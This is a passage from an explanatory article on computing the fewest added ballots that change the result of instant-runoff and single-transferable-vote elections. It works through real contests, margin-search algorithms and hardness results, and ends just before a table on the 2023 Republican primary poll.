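One of *a*'s supporters, who prefers *b* to *c*, could instead rank *d* first. Candidate *a* would still win, with four votes, and *b* would receive 0.25 of a vote from the smaller surplus. Then *d* would be eliminated, and this voter's ballot would skip *a* and pass to *b* at full value. Candidate *b* would win the seat with 2.25 votes to *c*'s 2. This tactic, called Woodall free riding, fails under Meek's version of STV, which would still assign part of the ballot to *a* after *d* was eliminated.

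The exception in Theorem 5.4, which Deshpande and colleagues call Case (A), arises when a candidate needs extra votes early on but not later. Such a candidate is ranked first on few ballots and lower on many. A small number of added ballots prevents an early elimination, and transfers alone then take the candidate past the quota. The added ballots become part of the surplus, so they can help another candidate. The campaign can't replace them with ballots that omit this candidate, who would then be eliminated early.

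Begich fits this description, since he needed extra votes only to outlast Palin. But Alaska was filling one seat, so the count would have ended with his victory and no surplus would have passed to anyone.

Even where the exception applies, the two candidates' interests differ. The winner gets the full benefit of the added ballots, while the other candidate normally gets a fraction of it. That candidate may do better if the partner loses, because the partner's ballots then transfer at full value.

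### Where the labels blur

A ballot that ranks Nguyen first and Engardio second helps a loser and also ranks the strategist. Deshpande and colleagues describe such ballots as both selfish and altruistic to losers. Under the definitions used here, they are altruistic additions because they rank another candidate ahead of the strategist.

*Simpler Than You Think* applies the labels to whole plans. A candidate's strategy is "selfish" if the smallest addition contains only ballots naming that candidate alone, and "non-selfish" if every smallest addition has to include a ballot naming somebody else. When a selfish plan and an altruistic one tie for the fewest ballots, the strategy does not count as non-selfish, so the study's totals show only how often a campaign would have had to name a rival.

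A ballot's type can also depend on how many others are added. With 1,605 new ballots for Nguyen, each is altruistic to a loser. Two more would make Nguyen win, so all 1,607 would have helped a winner, even though the names on them are the same.

Putting the strategist second is still a sensible precaution. If Nguyen were eliminated early, the new ballots would move to Engardio instead of exhausting. When Deshpande and colleagues made this change to their polling-based plans, each strategist's chance of reaching the last two improved. In District 7, however, it would not have made Engardio the winner if the plan had fallen just short. If 797 such ballots had been added and Nguyen had lost the tie-break, Engardio would have lost to Melgar in the last round by 17,167 votes to 18,561.

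## What each elimination order costs to bring about

In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, Maya Wiley was eliminated in third place, 12,204 votes behind Kathryn Garcia, and Eric Adams then beat Garcia by 7,197. *Simpler Than You Think* puts Wiley's victory gap, the fewest added votes she needed to win, at 8.2 percent of the ballots, or about 77,000. With only 12,205 more votes, she would have outlasted Garcia and then lost to Adams. The official table can't show that loss because it depends on the lower choices on Garcia's 266,932 ballots, and the count never used those choices.

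A round-by-round table records only one of the more than six billion elimination orders possible with 13 candidates. Under every other order, different ballots transfer, and a different number of added votes is needed to bring that order about. A candidate's victory gap is the smallest number of added votes needed to bring about any order in which that candidate wins.

### When the last round misleads

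The figure people usually take from the table is the winner's lead in the last round. Many jurisdictions recount automatically when this lead is small enough. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) points out that such a rule misses some close elections. In the New South Wales seat of Balmain in 2011, the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round. One round earlier, they had led Labor by only 775 votes. Labor's elimination then gave the Greens 4,557 votes and the Liberals 1,371. About 775 more Labor votes would have eliminated the Greens instead.

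Blom and colleagues also calculated the fewest added ballots that would have changed the winner in 28 American contests. In 26 of them, this number equalled the last-round lead. In the other two, it was much smaller. In the 2008 race for assessor of Pierce County, Washington, 2,221 added ballots would have been enough, although the last-round lead was 7,299. In Aspen's 2009 city council election, 70 would have been enough, although the lead was 323. These figures assume that ties go the way the campaign wants.

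A small example shows how the difference arises. It comes from the same paper, which takes it from earlier work by Magrino and colleagues.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 40 | *A*, *C*, *B*, *D* |
| 21 | *B*, *C*, *A*, *D* |
| 10 | *C*, *A*, *B*, *D* |
| 10 | *C*, *A*, *D* |
| 5 | *D*, *B*, *C*, *A* |

*D* is eliminated first, then *C*, and *A* beats *B* by 60 votes to 26. Despite this margin, seven more first-choice votes for *C* would change the winner. After *D*'s elimination, *C* would have 27 votes to *B*'s 26, so *B* would be eliminated next. All of *B*'s ballots would pass to *C*, and *C* would beat *A* by 53 to 40.

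### An order as a set of inequalities

To price an order, we first need to write down what must be true for it to happen. Number the candidates by elimination, so that *c*₁ goes out first and *c*ₘ wins. Let *V*ⱼ(*c*) be the number of original ballots that count for *c* in round *j*, and let *A*ⱼ(*c*) be the number of added ballots that do. The order happens if, in every round *j*, each candidate *c* who is due to stay in satisfies

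*V*ⱼ(*c*) + *A*ⱼ(*c*) > *V*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ) + *A*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ).

Every other remaining candidate must have more votes than the one to be eliminated. The totals *V*ⱼ depend only on which candidates remain, and the elimination order determines that in advance, so the totals are constants.

With three candidates there are three inequalities, two for the first round and one for the last. In District 7, take the order in which Melgar goes out first, Nguyen second and Engardio wins. If the campaign adds *e* first-choice votes for Engardio and *n* for Nguyen, the conditions are

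- 10,855 + *n* > 11,652 (Nguyen outlasts Melgar)
- 14,119 + *e* > 11,652 (Engardio outlasts Melgar)
- 18,169 + *e* > 16,563 + *n* (Engardio beats Nguyen)

The smallest solution is *n* = 798 and *e* = 0. When *e* = 0, the first and third conditions give the range of workable additions found earlier, from 798 to 1,605.

Fixing the elimination order also reduces the number of different ballots to consider. If a ballot ranks *B* above *A*, and *A* is eliminated before *B*, the ballot never counts for *A*, so crossing out *A* changes nothing. After such deletions, every ballot lists its candidates in the order they are eliminated. With three candidates, the 15 possible rankings reduce to seven for any one order.

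In 2011, Magrino and colleagues used this grouping to turn the problem into a linear program, which minimizes a total subject to inequalities like those above. In their program, the total is the number of changed ballots. Blom and colleagues adapted it to additions by forbidding changes to the original ballots and letting the number of ballots grow.

### Filling the shortfalls

A general-purpose solver isn't necessary for added ballots. Deshpande and colleagues give a simpler procedure called SmartAllocation, which works through the order one round at a time. It is a "greedy" algorithm, meaning that it does the least needed in each round without looking ahead. For IRV it has four steps:

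1. Count the votes in the current round, including any added so far.
2. For each candidate due to stay in, find how many more votes that candidate needs to be one ahead of the candidate due to go out.
3. Supply those votes, using added ballots whose candidates have already gone out before creating any new ones.
4. Eliminate the candidate due to go out, transfer the ballots and move to the next round.

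In the third step, the campaign reuses a ballot by adding another name at the end of it. Suppose a campaign in the 86-ballot election wants *C* to go out first, then *D*, then *A*, leaving *B* as the winner. In the first round, *D* has five votes to *C*'s 20 and needs 16 more, while *B* already has 21 and needs none. Once *C* goes out, *B* and *D* are tied on 21, so *B* needs one more vote to outlast *D*. *D*'s five original ballots then pass to *B*, who has 27 votes to *A*'s 60 and needs another 34.

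The 16 ballots added for *D* can now transfer to another candidate. Ranking *B* second on them supplies 16 of the 34 votes needed, and 18 new ballots supply the rest. The total is 16 + 1 + 18 = 35 added ballots, of which 16 rank *D* and then *B*, and 19 rank only *B*. If each ballot could carry only one name, the same elimination order would take 51 added ballots.

Reusing added ballots requires at least four candidates. With three, the first candidate eliminated never receives any added ballots, and the count ends when the second is eliminated. *Simpler Than You Think* gives a real example with more candidates, the 2021 race in New York's council District 23. It reports the number of added ballots needed for six elimination orders that would have elected the candidate who finished fourth, which ranges from 20.3 to 38.0 percent of the ballots cast. One order requires 33.4 percent, and nearly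 half of its added ballots rank a losing rival first and the strategist second.

Voters may also rank candidates who weren't part of the plan. If a freed ballot then passes to the wrong candidate, it can change who is eliminated in a later round. The same study therefore offers a version of the procedure that adds enough votes to withstand the worst possible transfers from freed ballots.

### Why the greedy method is optimal

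For a given elimination order, adding the fewest votes needed in each round also minimizes the total. In other problems, doing more early on can often reduce the total, but here it can't. Deshpande and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1 by induction on the rounds that need extra votes. For IRV, a more direct argument also works.

Any other plan that produces the same order must put at least as many added ballots behind each surviving candidate in the first round as the greedy plan does, because the greedy plan adds only the minimum. Those ballots stay with their candidates until the candidates are eliminated. Giving a candidate more than the minimum doesn't reduce the number of ballots needed overall, and when that candidate is due to be eliminated, the extra votes raise the total that everyone else has to beat. So the other plan must also give every candidate at least as many added ballots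 as the greedy plan does in each later round.

The greedy plan adds a new ballot only when all its earlier ones are counting for a candidate. Its total is therefore the number of added ballots in use in the round that uses the most. Any other plan needs at least that many in the same round, so no plan can add fewer.

The late additions don't disturb the earlier rounds either. A ballot added for *B* in the last round ranks *B* first, so it counts for *B* from the start and only makes *B* safer in rounds that *B* was going to survive anyway.

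### What changes with several seats

Under STV, a round can end with a candidate being elected instead of eliminated, so a plan has to specify which happens in each round as well as the order. The quota also rises as the campaign adds ballots. Deshpande and colleagues handle this by first choosing a budget of added ballots, which fixes the quota, and then running the greedy procedure. They repeat this, halving the range of possible budgets each time, until the number of ballots used equals the budget.

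Adding fewer ballots sometimes makes the plan impossible, because it lowers the quota and the plan relies on a candidate falling short of the quota in a particular round. The campaign then has to add some ballots just to keep the quota high.

Surplus transfers make the inequalities nonlinear, because added ballots can change the value of existing ones. Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, give an example with three seats, 1,230 ballots and a quota of 308. One candidate has 510 votes, so each of that candidate's ballots transfers at a value of 202/510, or about 0.396. Adding ten ballots that name only this candidate would raise the quota to 311 and the value of each ballot, including the original 510, to 209/520, or about 0.402. Blom and colleagues, who study changing ballots rather than adding them, find the exact calculation intractable for long orders.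 They instead merge runs of eliminated candidates into a single "super candidate", which gives a lower bound on the number of ballots that must be changed.

Theorem 3.1 also covers STV, with a small exception caused by fractional transfers. Suppose 100 voters fill two seats and the quota is 34. Candidate *w* has 40 first choices, and half of these ballots rank *s* next while the other half rank *t*. Candidates *s* and *t* have 19 first choices each, and *x* has 22. After *w* wins, the surplus of six votes brings *s* and *t* up to 22 each, level with *x*. If the plan requires *x* to be eliminated next, the greedy procedure adds one ballot for *s* and one for *t*. But a single extra ballot for *w* is enough, because the quota stays at 34, the surplus rises to seven, and *s* and *t* each get 3.41 votes from it instead of 3.

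### The six orders in District 7

The nine ballot types in the District 7 table are enough to calculate the fewest added votes that would produce each possible order of the last three candidates. The first column lists the candidates in order of elimination, with the winner last.

| Order | Added for Engardio | Added for Melgar | Added for Nguyen | Price | Last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
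| Nguyen, Engardio, Melgar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Melgar 18,561, Engardio 16,370 |
| Nguyen, Melgar, Engardio | 2,192 | 0 | 0 | 2,192 | Engardio 18,562, Melgar 18,561 |
| Melgar, Nguyen, Engardio | 0 | 0 | 798 | 798 | Engardio 18,169, Nguyen 17,361 |
| Melgar, Engardio, Nguyen | 0 | 0 | 1,607 | 1,607 | Nguyen 18,170, Engardio 18,169 |
| Engardio, Nguyen, Melgar | 0 | 2,468 | 3,265 | 5,733 | Melgar 19,357, Nguyen 17,436 |
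| Engardio, Melgar, Nguyen | 0 | 2,468 | 5,187 | 7,655 | Nguyen 19,358, Melgar 19,357 |

The first row is the real count. The next two rows show Engardio's two ways of winning. The victory gap is 798, the smaller number of added votes in those two rows.

The last two rows require far more added votes because Engardio has the most votes of the three. To eliminate Engardio first, a campaign must raise both Melgar and Nguyen above 14,119, which takes 2,468 votes for Melgar and 3,265 for Nguyen. Engardio's ballots then favour Melgar over Nguyen by 5,237 to 3,316, so electing Nguyen takes another 1,922 votes. The total is 7,655, nearly five times the number needed if Nguyen faces Engardio in the last round.

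All six figures for added votes assume that the other four candidates are eliminated first, as they were in 2020. Plans that keep one of those four in longer would need separate figures.

### A floor under the price

The last inequality of any elimination order gives a quick lower limit on the number of ballots needed to bring that order about. In the last round, the strategist faces a single opponent. If the strategist loses to that opponent head-to-head by *d* votes on the original ballots, winning takes at least *d* + 1 added ballots, because each one can improve the strategist's margin by at most one vote. This limit holds regardless of who was eliminated earlier.

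The strategist must face somebody in the last round. The victory gap is therefore at least

1 + the smallest head-to-head deficit against any possible last opponent.

If the strategist would beat one of those opponents on the original ballots, the limit is zero and gives no information.

For Nguyen, the deficits are 1,606 against Engardio and 2,718 against Melgar. The floor is 1,607, which is exactly what Nguyen needs from first-choice votes alone. With the same three candidates left, no plan can use fewer votes, however it distributes support among Nguyen's rivals. Engardio's floor is 2,192 against Melgar but zero against Nguyen, whom Engardio already beats. The smaller plan adds 798 votes to get Nguyen into the last round.

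The word "possible" matters because most candidates could beat somebody in a large field. Deshpande and colleagues use a head-to-head comparison in the Republican primary poll of September 2023, where Donald Trump had 47.6 percent of first choices. Ron DeSantis, his closest rival in a head-to-head count, needed 12.87 percent more votes to beat him. Facing someone else in the last round would have taken far more. To eliminate Trump before then, at least two other candidates would each have to exceed 47.6 percent. With Trump's own votes, that makes more than 142.8 percent of the original ballots, so the campaign would have to add at least 42.8 percent. Any plan that adds fewer votes leaves Trump as the last opponent, so the minimum is 12.87 percent.

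The lower bound for a single opponent is the simplest case of a more general method, which finds the fewest added votes needed to produce the end of an elimination order and ignores the conditions for the earlier rounds. Leaving out conditions can never increase the number of votes needed, so the result is a lower bound for the whole order. *Towards Computing Victory Margins in STV Elections* (2017) applies the same idea to STV but uses the beginning of an order instead, because surplus transfers make the value of a ballot late in the count depend on the earlier rounds.

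### When helping a rival can save votes

Suppose a strategist adds only first-choice votes for their own candidate, and the last round takes the most added votes to win. The total added is then the minimum needed to beat that final opponent, so no plan ending against the same opponent can use fewer votes. Helping a rival can save votes only if it changes the final opponent, as it does for Engardio.

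If an earlier round determines how many first-choice votes the strategist *s* would have to add for itself, *s* may be able to win with fewer added votes and still face the same last opponent. Suppose that, of 126 ballots, 60 rank only *z*, 25 rank only *s*, 21 rank *y* and then *s*, and 20 rank *x*, *y* and *s* in that order. In the original count, *x* goes out first and *y* rises to 41 votes. Then *s* goes out with 25, and *z* wins. If *s* adds only first-choice votes for itself, it needs 17 to outlast *y*, and then beats *z* easily.

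Adding two votes for *x* achieves the same result. They put *x* on 22, one ahead of *y*, so *y* goes out first and *y*'s ballots lift *s* to 46. Then *x* goes out, the 20 original *x* ballots pass to *s*, and *s* beats *z* by 66 to 60. In both plans *s* faces *z* last, but this one needs 15 fewer added votes.

The floor does not reflect this saving, because *s* already beats *z* head to head. In the 86-ballot election, *C* would also beat each of the other three candidates head to head, but still needs seven more votes to win. Candidates like these need added votes only to get through the earlier rounds, so finding the smallest number means comparing the elimination orders that take them to the last round.

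## Searching for the cheapest addition, and how hard the search is

To find a candidate's victory gap, a program has to compare how many added votes different elimination orders require. With *n* candidates there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and each candidate wins in an equal share of them. Five candidates give 120 orders, ten give about 3.6 million and thirteen give about 6.2 billion. A computer can quickly calculate the fewest added votes needed for one order, in time proportional to the number of candidates multiplied by the number of different rankings on the ballots. With five or six candidates, it can do this for every order and pick the one that needs the fewest.

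This takes too long when there are many candidates. Deshpande and colleagues estimated that calculating the fewest added votes needed to produce each possible order of the 13 candidates in the Republican primary poll of September 2023 would take about 1,186 days. Their own method took 21 seconds on a laptop, nearly all of it spent showing that eight of the candidates could not affect the result.

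### Dropping candidates who cannot matter

If the weakest candidates will all be eliminated before anyone else, their order of elimination doesn't affect the later rounds, because the totals depend only on who is still in the count. Researchers can delete these candidates, transfer their ballots to the next choices and search the smaller field. But they must first make sure that no addition within the limit on added ballots would keep one of the deleted candidates in.

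Theorem 3.2 in Deshpande and colleagues' paper gives a test for removing a group of candidates at the bottom, given a budget of *B* added ballots. The whole group can be removed if each member would still have fewer votes than every candidate outside the group, even if all the other members had already been eliminated and that member received all *B* ballots.

Of the eight weak candidates in the poll, Mike Pence, the former vice president, came closest to catching the leading five. With the other seven weak candidates gone, Pence had 4.92 percent of the vote and each of the five had at least 9.92 percent. A budget of 5 percent would bring Pence level with the lowest of the five but not past him. Senator Tim Scott was the next closest, trailing by 5.56 points. Removing all eight left five candidates, 100 rankings and 120 orders. Finding the best plan for each remaining candidate then took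 about a second.

A smaller budget lets the test remove more candidates. If every candidate is within *B* votes of every other throughout the count, the test removes nobody and all *n*! orders remain. The 5 percent budget was too small to show how many added votes it would take to beat Donald Trump, so the researchers relied on the head-to-head floor there.

### Where the tests go wrong

The published test is incomplete because it checks only the point at which one member of the group is left. By then the leading candidates have received the other members' ballots, so they are harder to overtake than they were earlier in the count.

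Suppose that, of 59 ballots, 29 rank only *h*, 11 rank *g* then *x*, 10 rank *x* then *g*, and 9 rank *y*, then *g*, then *x*. In the original count, *y* and then *x* are eliminated, and *g* beats *h* by 30 votes to 29. With a budget of five added votes, the test removes *x* and *y*. Without *y*, *x* trails *g* by 10 votes to 20, and without *x*, *y* trails *g* by 9 to 21. Five more votes would not save the trailing candidate in either case.

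Yet five added ballots can elect *x*. If two of them rank only *x* and three rank only *y*, both candidates have 12 votes, and *g*, with 11, is eliminated first. All of *g*'s ballots pass to *x*, which then has 23. Then *y* is eliminated, nine of *y*'s ballots pass to *x*, and *x* beats *h* by 32 to 29.

A sound test must also show that the budget can't keep several members of the group ahead of a leading candidate at the same time. In this poll, each of the five leaders started with at least 7.7 percent, while Pence could have at most 4.92 percent and any other member of the group at most 4.35. Keeping two members of the group ahead of a leader would take at least 2.78 + 3.35 = 6.13 percent, which is over the budget. Deshpande and colleagues were therefore right to drop the eight candidates, although their theorem does not hold in general.

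*Simpler Than You Think* uses a stronger test that removes more candidates. A weak candidate might outlast one leading candidate but be certain to be eliminated in the next round. The test removes this candidate too if the budget is too small to save both. In 18 of 33 contests with at least six candidates, it raised the largest budget the study could handle, by 31 percent on average.

But a spoiler can help the strategist by outlasting one strong candidate and then going out. In the 126-ballot election described earlier, two added votes for *x* eliminate *y*, *x* goes out next, and *s* wins. Under the stronger test with a budget of two, *x* might outlast *y* but would certainly go out in the following round, so the test removes *x*. The ballots for *x* then pass to *y*, who has 41 votes to 25 for *s*, and the ordinary test removes *s* as well, even though two added ballots would make *s*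 win. This example contradicts the study's Theorem 2.1, which says that the stronger test never changes the optimal answer.

The researchers could search fields of up to ten candidates in full, so they did not have to rely on either test for those. A nine-candidate search took about four hours and a ten-candidate search about two days. To reach ten, they spread the work over several processors and had the program store the opening rounds that had already used up the budget, so that it could skip any remaining elimination orders that began with the same rounds.

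Seven of the New York contests had between 11 and 15 candidates, and Portland's four council districts had between 16 and 30. In these contests, the program may have discarded a plan that needed few votes before calculating how many it needed, so the results are less certain than those for contests with fewer candidates. In New York's council District 26, which had 15 candidates, the study could only test additions of up to 8.5 percent. It found none that changed the winner. By searching only the top ten candidates, it estimated the margin at no more than 9.02 percent.

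### Searching backwards from the winner

Researchers who study election audits had already found another way to avoid calculating the minimum number of votes needed for every elimination order. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the announced result and continue until they have strong enough evidence that the right candidate won. A closer election needs a larger sample, so the auditors have to know the margin.

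*Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (Magrino, Rivest and Shen, 2011) uses a branch-and-bound search that builds each elimination order from its end. The search starts with the possible new winners, then considers who might come second to each, then third, and so on. For each partial ending, it calculates a lower bound on the number of vote changes needed to produce any order with that ending. If the bound is at least as high as the lowest total found so far for a complete order, the search discards every order with that ending.

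The 2011 method calculated each bound by solving a linear program for the candidates in the ending, ignoring everyone else. In 2015, Blom and colleagues added a bound that also uses the candidates who must have been eliminated earlier. Suppose *e* must be eliminated before *c*, a candidate in the ending. When *e* is eliminated, *e* has at least as many votes as first choices, and *c* has at most as many votes as there are ballots that rank *c* above *e* and everyone else in the ending. If *e*'s first choices exceed that number, added ballots have to make up the difference. This bound takes only a subtraction, so the program can often discard an ending without solving a linear program.

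In the 86-ballot election from the previous section, *A* beats *B* by 60 votes to 26. Adding 35 votes for *B* would change the result, so the search only needs to consider additions of fewer than 35 ballots.

| Ending (winner last) | At least this many added ballots | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| *C* | 0 | no shortfall |
| *B* | 15 | *A* has 40 first choices, and 26 ballots rank *B* above *A* |
| *D* | 36 | *A* has 40 first choices, and 5 ballots rank *D* above *A* |
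| *A*, *C* | 2 | *B* has 21 first choices, and *C* has at most 20 votes while *A* and *B* are in |
| *B*, *C* | 21 | *A* has 40 first choices, and *C* has at most 20 votes while *A* and *B* are in |
| *D*, *C* | 36 | *A* has 40 first choices, and *D* has at most 5 votes |
| *B*, *A*, *C* | 7 | *B* has 26 votes and *C* has 20 once *D* is out |
| *D*, *A*, *C* | 17 | *B* has 21 first choices, and *D* has 5 votes |

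The program starts with the three possible new winners and immediately discards *D*. It then extends the ending with the lowest bound, *C*, by adding each possible runner-up. *A*, *C* now has the lowest bound, so the program extends it next and gets bounds of 7 and 17. Adding *D* at the front of *B*, *A*, *C* completes an order, which requires seven added ballots. All the other endings have bounds above seven, so the search ends. The program calculated the exact number of added ballots for only one of the eighteen orders that would have changed the winner.

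### Results from real elections

Most of this research measures margins in changed ballots rather than added ones, which suits an auditor worried about misread ballots. *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) defines the margin this way. Such margins are often about half the number of ballots a campaign would have to add.

Blom and colleagues compared the two methods on 29 American elections held between 2007 and 2014, stopping any search that ran for more than 12 hours. The table lists the contests with the most candidates and one smaller contest. Both margins are measured in changed ballots.

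| Contest | Candidates | 2011 method | 2015 method | Linear programs solved in 2015 | True margin | Last-round margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 19 | 1,111 | 3,650 |
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 65 s | 1.0 s | 224 | 35 | 162 |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 91 s | 0.02 s | 4 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| Oakland mayor, 2014 | 17 | over 12 h | 5.1 s | 234 | 10,201 | 10,201 |
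| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | over 12 h | 1.3 s | 94 | 50,837 | 50,837 |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | over 12 h | 1.2 s | 2 | 6,949 | 6,949 |

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how long the search takes. Minneapolis had 36 candidates, which allow about 4 × 10⁴¹ elimination orders, but the program had to solve only two linear programs. Aspen had 11 candidates and needed 224. Most of the Minneapolis candidates were so far behind that the program could use a subtraction to rule out any ending that included them. In Aspen, many orders required nearly as few added votes as the best one, so the program had to examine them more closely.

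Besides Pierce County and Aspen, the true margin was below the last-round margin in only one of the 29 contests, a 2012 race for Oakland's city council. Changing 386 ballots would have changed the result of that race, and its last-round margin was 684.

The version for added ballots was just as fast. It took 1.2 seconds for Minneapolis and 4.8 seconds for the 2014 Oakland race, the slowest of the 28 contests with published figures. Deshpande and colleagues' estimate of 1,186 days is therefore the time needed to calculate the added ballots for every order, not the time the best existing method would take. The branch-and-bound search also needs no separate test for irrelevant candidates. Running it on the large New York fields would show whether *Simpler Than You Think* missed any ways to change those results with few added ballots.

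These searches look for the smallest change that elects anybody other than the winner, whereas a victory gap is defined for one particular candidate. In *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017) adapted the method by starting only from endings in which a chosen candidate, or a candidate from a chosen party, wins, and left the rest of the search unchanged.

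They used it on the 2015 election for the lower house of New South Wales, which has 93 single-member seats. In the seat of Sydney, changing 2,864 ballots would have been enough to unseat the winner, but electing the Labor candidate would have taken 5,583. In five seats the true margin was smaller than the last-round margin. The largest proportional difference was in Lismore, where the last-round margin was 1,173 but changing 209 ballots would have been enough to defeat the National Party.

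Adding up the smallest margins in different seats shows how close the whole election was. The governing Liberal–National coalition won 54 seats and would have lost its majority by losing eight of them. Changing as few as 10,398 of the 4.56 million votes cast in the state would have changed the winner in its eight closest seats, including Lismore.

### Several seats

There are far more cases to search when there is more than one seat. For 16 candidates, each order has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable patterns of elections and eliminations. Deshpande and colleagues show that most of these are impossible, because at most *k* candidates can reach the quota when there are *k* seats. In Portland's three-seat District 1, this leaves at most 696 patterns for each order.

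Even so, one additional candidate can make the search much longer. In District 1, with a budget of 4.7 percent, *Simpler Than You Think* removed eight of the 16 candidates, and the search over the remaining eight took 814 minutes. With a budget of 4.17 percent, it removed nine, and the search over the remaining seven took about 12 minutes.

The need for STV margins became obvious in Western Australia in 2013, when a recount of the state's Senate election found that 1,375 votes verified in the first count were missing. The dispute led to a new election in 2014. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017) point out in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* that a margin above 1,375 would have shown that the missing votes could not have changed the result.

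Their method extends the IRV search, but surplus transfers turn the linear program into a much harder nonlinear one. It found exact margins only in some small elections and gave lower bounds for larger ones. More recent work by Blom, Ek and colleagues also gives lower bounds. An upper bound is easier to get, because once only one seat is left and nobody has a quota, the remaining rounds work like an IRV count, and the IRV search can find a way to change who takes that seat.

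When ballots are lost, a pair of bounds is often enough to determine whether they could have changed the result. If fewer ballots are missing than the lower bound, they couldn't have. A campaign trying to change the result with the fewest added votes also needs to know which ballots to add, and a lower bound doesn't identify them.

### Why no known method is always fast

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

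John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the basic hardness result in 1991. Given the ballots already cast, deciding whether one more ballot can make a candidate *c* win under STV is NP-complete, even with a single seat. This is the same as deciding whether *c*'s victory gap is at most one, so calculating victory gaps exactly is NP-hard.

It doesn't matter whether the extra voter has to rank everyone, because if a short ballot elects the strategist, some full ranking does too. If the short ballot leaves out the strategist, the voter can add that name at the end, which gives the strategist an extra vote late in the count and can only help. The voter can then list the remaining candidates below the strategist, where they will never count.

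In 2012, Lirong Xia proved that calculating the margin of victory for STV, measured in changed ballots, is also NP-complete. Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang had shown in 2007 that a group of voters faces an NP-complete problem with as few as three candidates if the voters have different weights, as shareholders do. Each voter has to cast all their votes the same way, so the group has to divide unequal blocks into the right totals. When every ballot counts once, the problem is easy with three candidates because there are only six possible rankings to consider.

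None of these results directly covers control by adding voters, in which an organiser chooses from a list of actual people with known preferences. Bartholdi and Orlin's voter may submit any ranking. To give the organiser the same freedom, the list would need a person for each of the *n*! rankings, making it too long for even an efficient method to process. Establishing whether control by adding voters is hard under IRV therefore requires a separate proof.

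Blom and colleagues note that Bartholdi and Orlin's result concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of candidates, not the number of votes. Five candidates give 120 elimination orders to check however many people vote, so a national election with five candidates is easier to analyse than a club election with twenty.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

An NP-hardness proof is about the worst case. It shows that a method that is fast on every possible election could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. It does not rule out a method that is fast on nearly all the elections people hold.

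In Bartholdi and Orlin's problem, one added ballot can change who goes out in a round only if the lowest two candidates are within one vote of each other. A program can follow the count round by round and consider two possibilities only when it reaches such a near-tie. If there are no near-ties, it has one elimination order to check. With 20, it might have to check about a million. A hard election therefore needs many candidates and near-ties in many rounds, which is easy to construct but rare among real voters.

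In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Toby Walsh tested how often hard cases arise, using randomly generated ballots and samples from real elections. In almost every election, a computer could easily find a ballot that would let a single voter change the result, or prove that none existed. The branch-and-bound results are consistent with this for larger numbers of ballots, since all 29 American elections took about five seconds or less.

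Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Blom and colleagues cite Conitzer and Sandholm, who argued in a 2006 paper that no voting rule can make manipulation hard to calculate in most cases. They also cite proofs that, for a very general class of rules, a random change to a random voter's ballot has a non-negligible probability of altering the result. NP-hardness therefore gives IRV little practical protection from a campaign with a computer and accurate ballot data.

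The search becomes harder as the candidate gets further from winning. A small number of added votes can reverse only the close eliminations, so the program can discard most elimination orders immediately. If a candidate needs 40 percent more votes, that many additions can reverse many of the eliminations, so far more orders remain possible. This is why *Simpler Than You Think* could test additions of 40 percent or more in small fields but only 8.5 percent in the largest New York field.

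## Reaching the last two: the 2024 Republican primary poll

A candidate with no realistic chance of winning an IRV count may still be able to reach the last two, which only requires outlasting all but one rival. The result of the final round doesn't matter for this goal, so the last inequality in the elimination order no longer applies, and neither does the head-to-head floor.

The final round no longer counts towards the selfish price either, so reaching the last two can never take more first-choice votes than winning. In District 7, Nguyen needed 1,607 added votes to win but only 798 to reach the last two. Engardio was already in the last two.

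Second place can be worth having in politics. Deshpande and colleagues mention later nominations, cabinet posts and the chance of a late surprise. They used a poll on the 2024 Republican presidential primary to study both winning and finishing second. Helping a rival did not reduce the number of added votes a candidate needed to win, but it saved many of the votes needed to finish second.

### The poll and the count

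On September 28–30, 2023, the polling firm WPA Intelligence and FairVote, a nonprofit that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, asked 801 likely Republican primary voters to rank 13 candidates. The researchers treat the poll as a rough analogy for the primary because Republicans choose their nominee through state contests over several months, with candidates dropping out along the way, rather than with a single national ranked ballot.

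Donald Trump had 47.6 percent of first choices, Ron DeSantis 12.7, Vivek Ramaswamy 12.6, Chris Christie 8.5 and Nikki Haley 7.7. The first eight rounds eliminated the eight weakest candidates, and the count then continued as follows (all figures are percentages of respondents).

| Candidate | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trump | 48.4 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 62.3 |
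| Haley | 11.9 | 20.3 | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Ramaswamy | 14.8 | 15.8 | 20.7 | out |
| DeSantis | 14.1 | 15.2 | out | |
| Christie | 10.8 | out | | |

Haley started fifth and finished second, mostly because 8.4 of Christie's 10.8 points transferred to her when he was eliminated. In that round, she was 1.1 points away from being eliminated herself.

The count never used the lower choices of Trump's supporters, who made up nearly half the sample. Otis and Laverty report in *New ranked choice poll examines the Republican presidential field after second debate* that 39 percent of these supporters ranked DeSantis second and 33 percent ranked Ramaswamy second. DeSantis would have beaten every candidate except Trump head to head, including Haley, yet he finished fourth. Trump was certain to be one of the last two, and only the rankings of people who ranked another candidate first could affect who joined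 him.

### To win, add votes for yourself

The next table shows how many added ballots each challenger needed, as a percentage of the original ballots. In the third column, the added ballots can only be first-choice votes for that challenger, while in the last column they can be any ballots.

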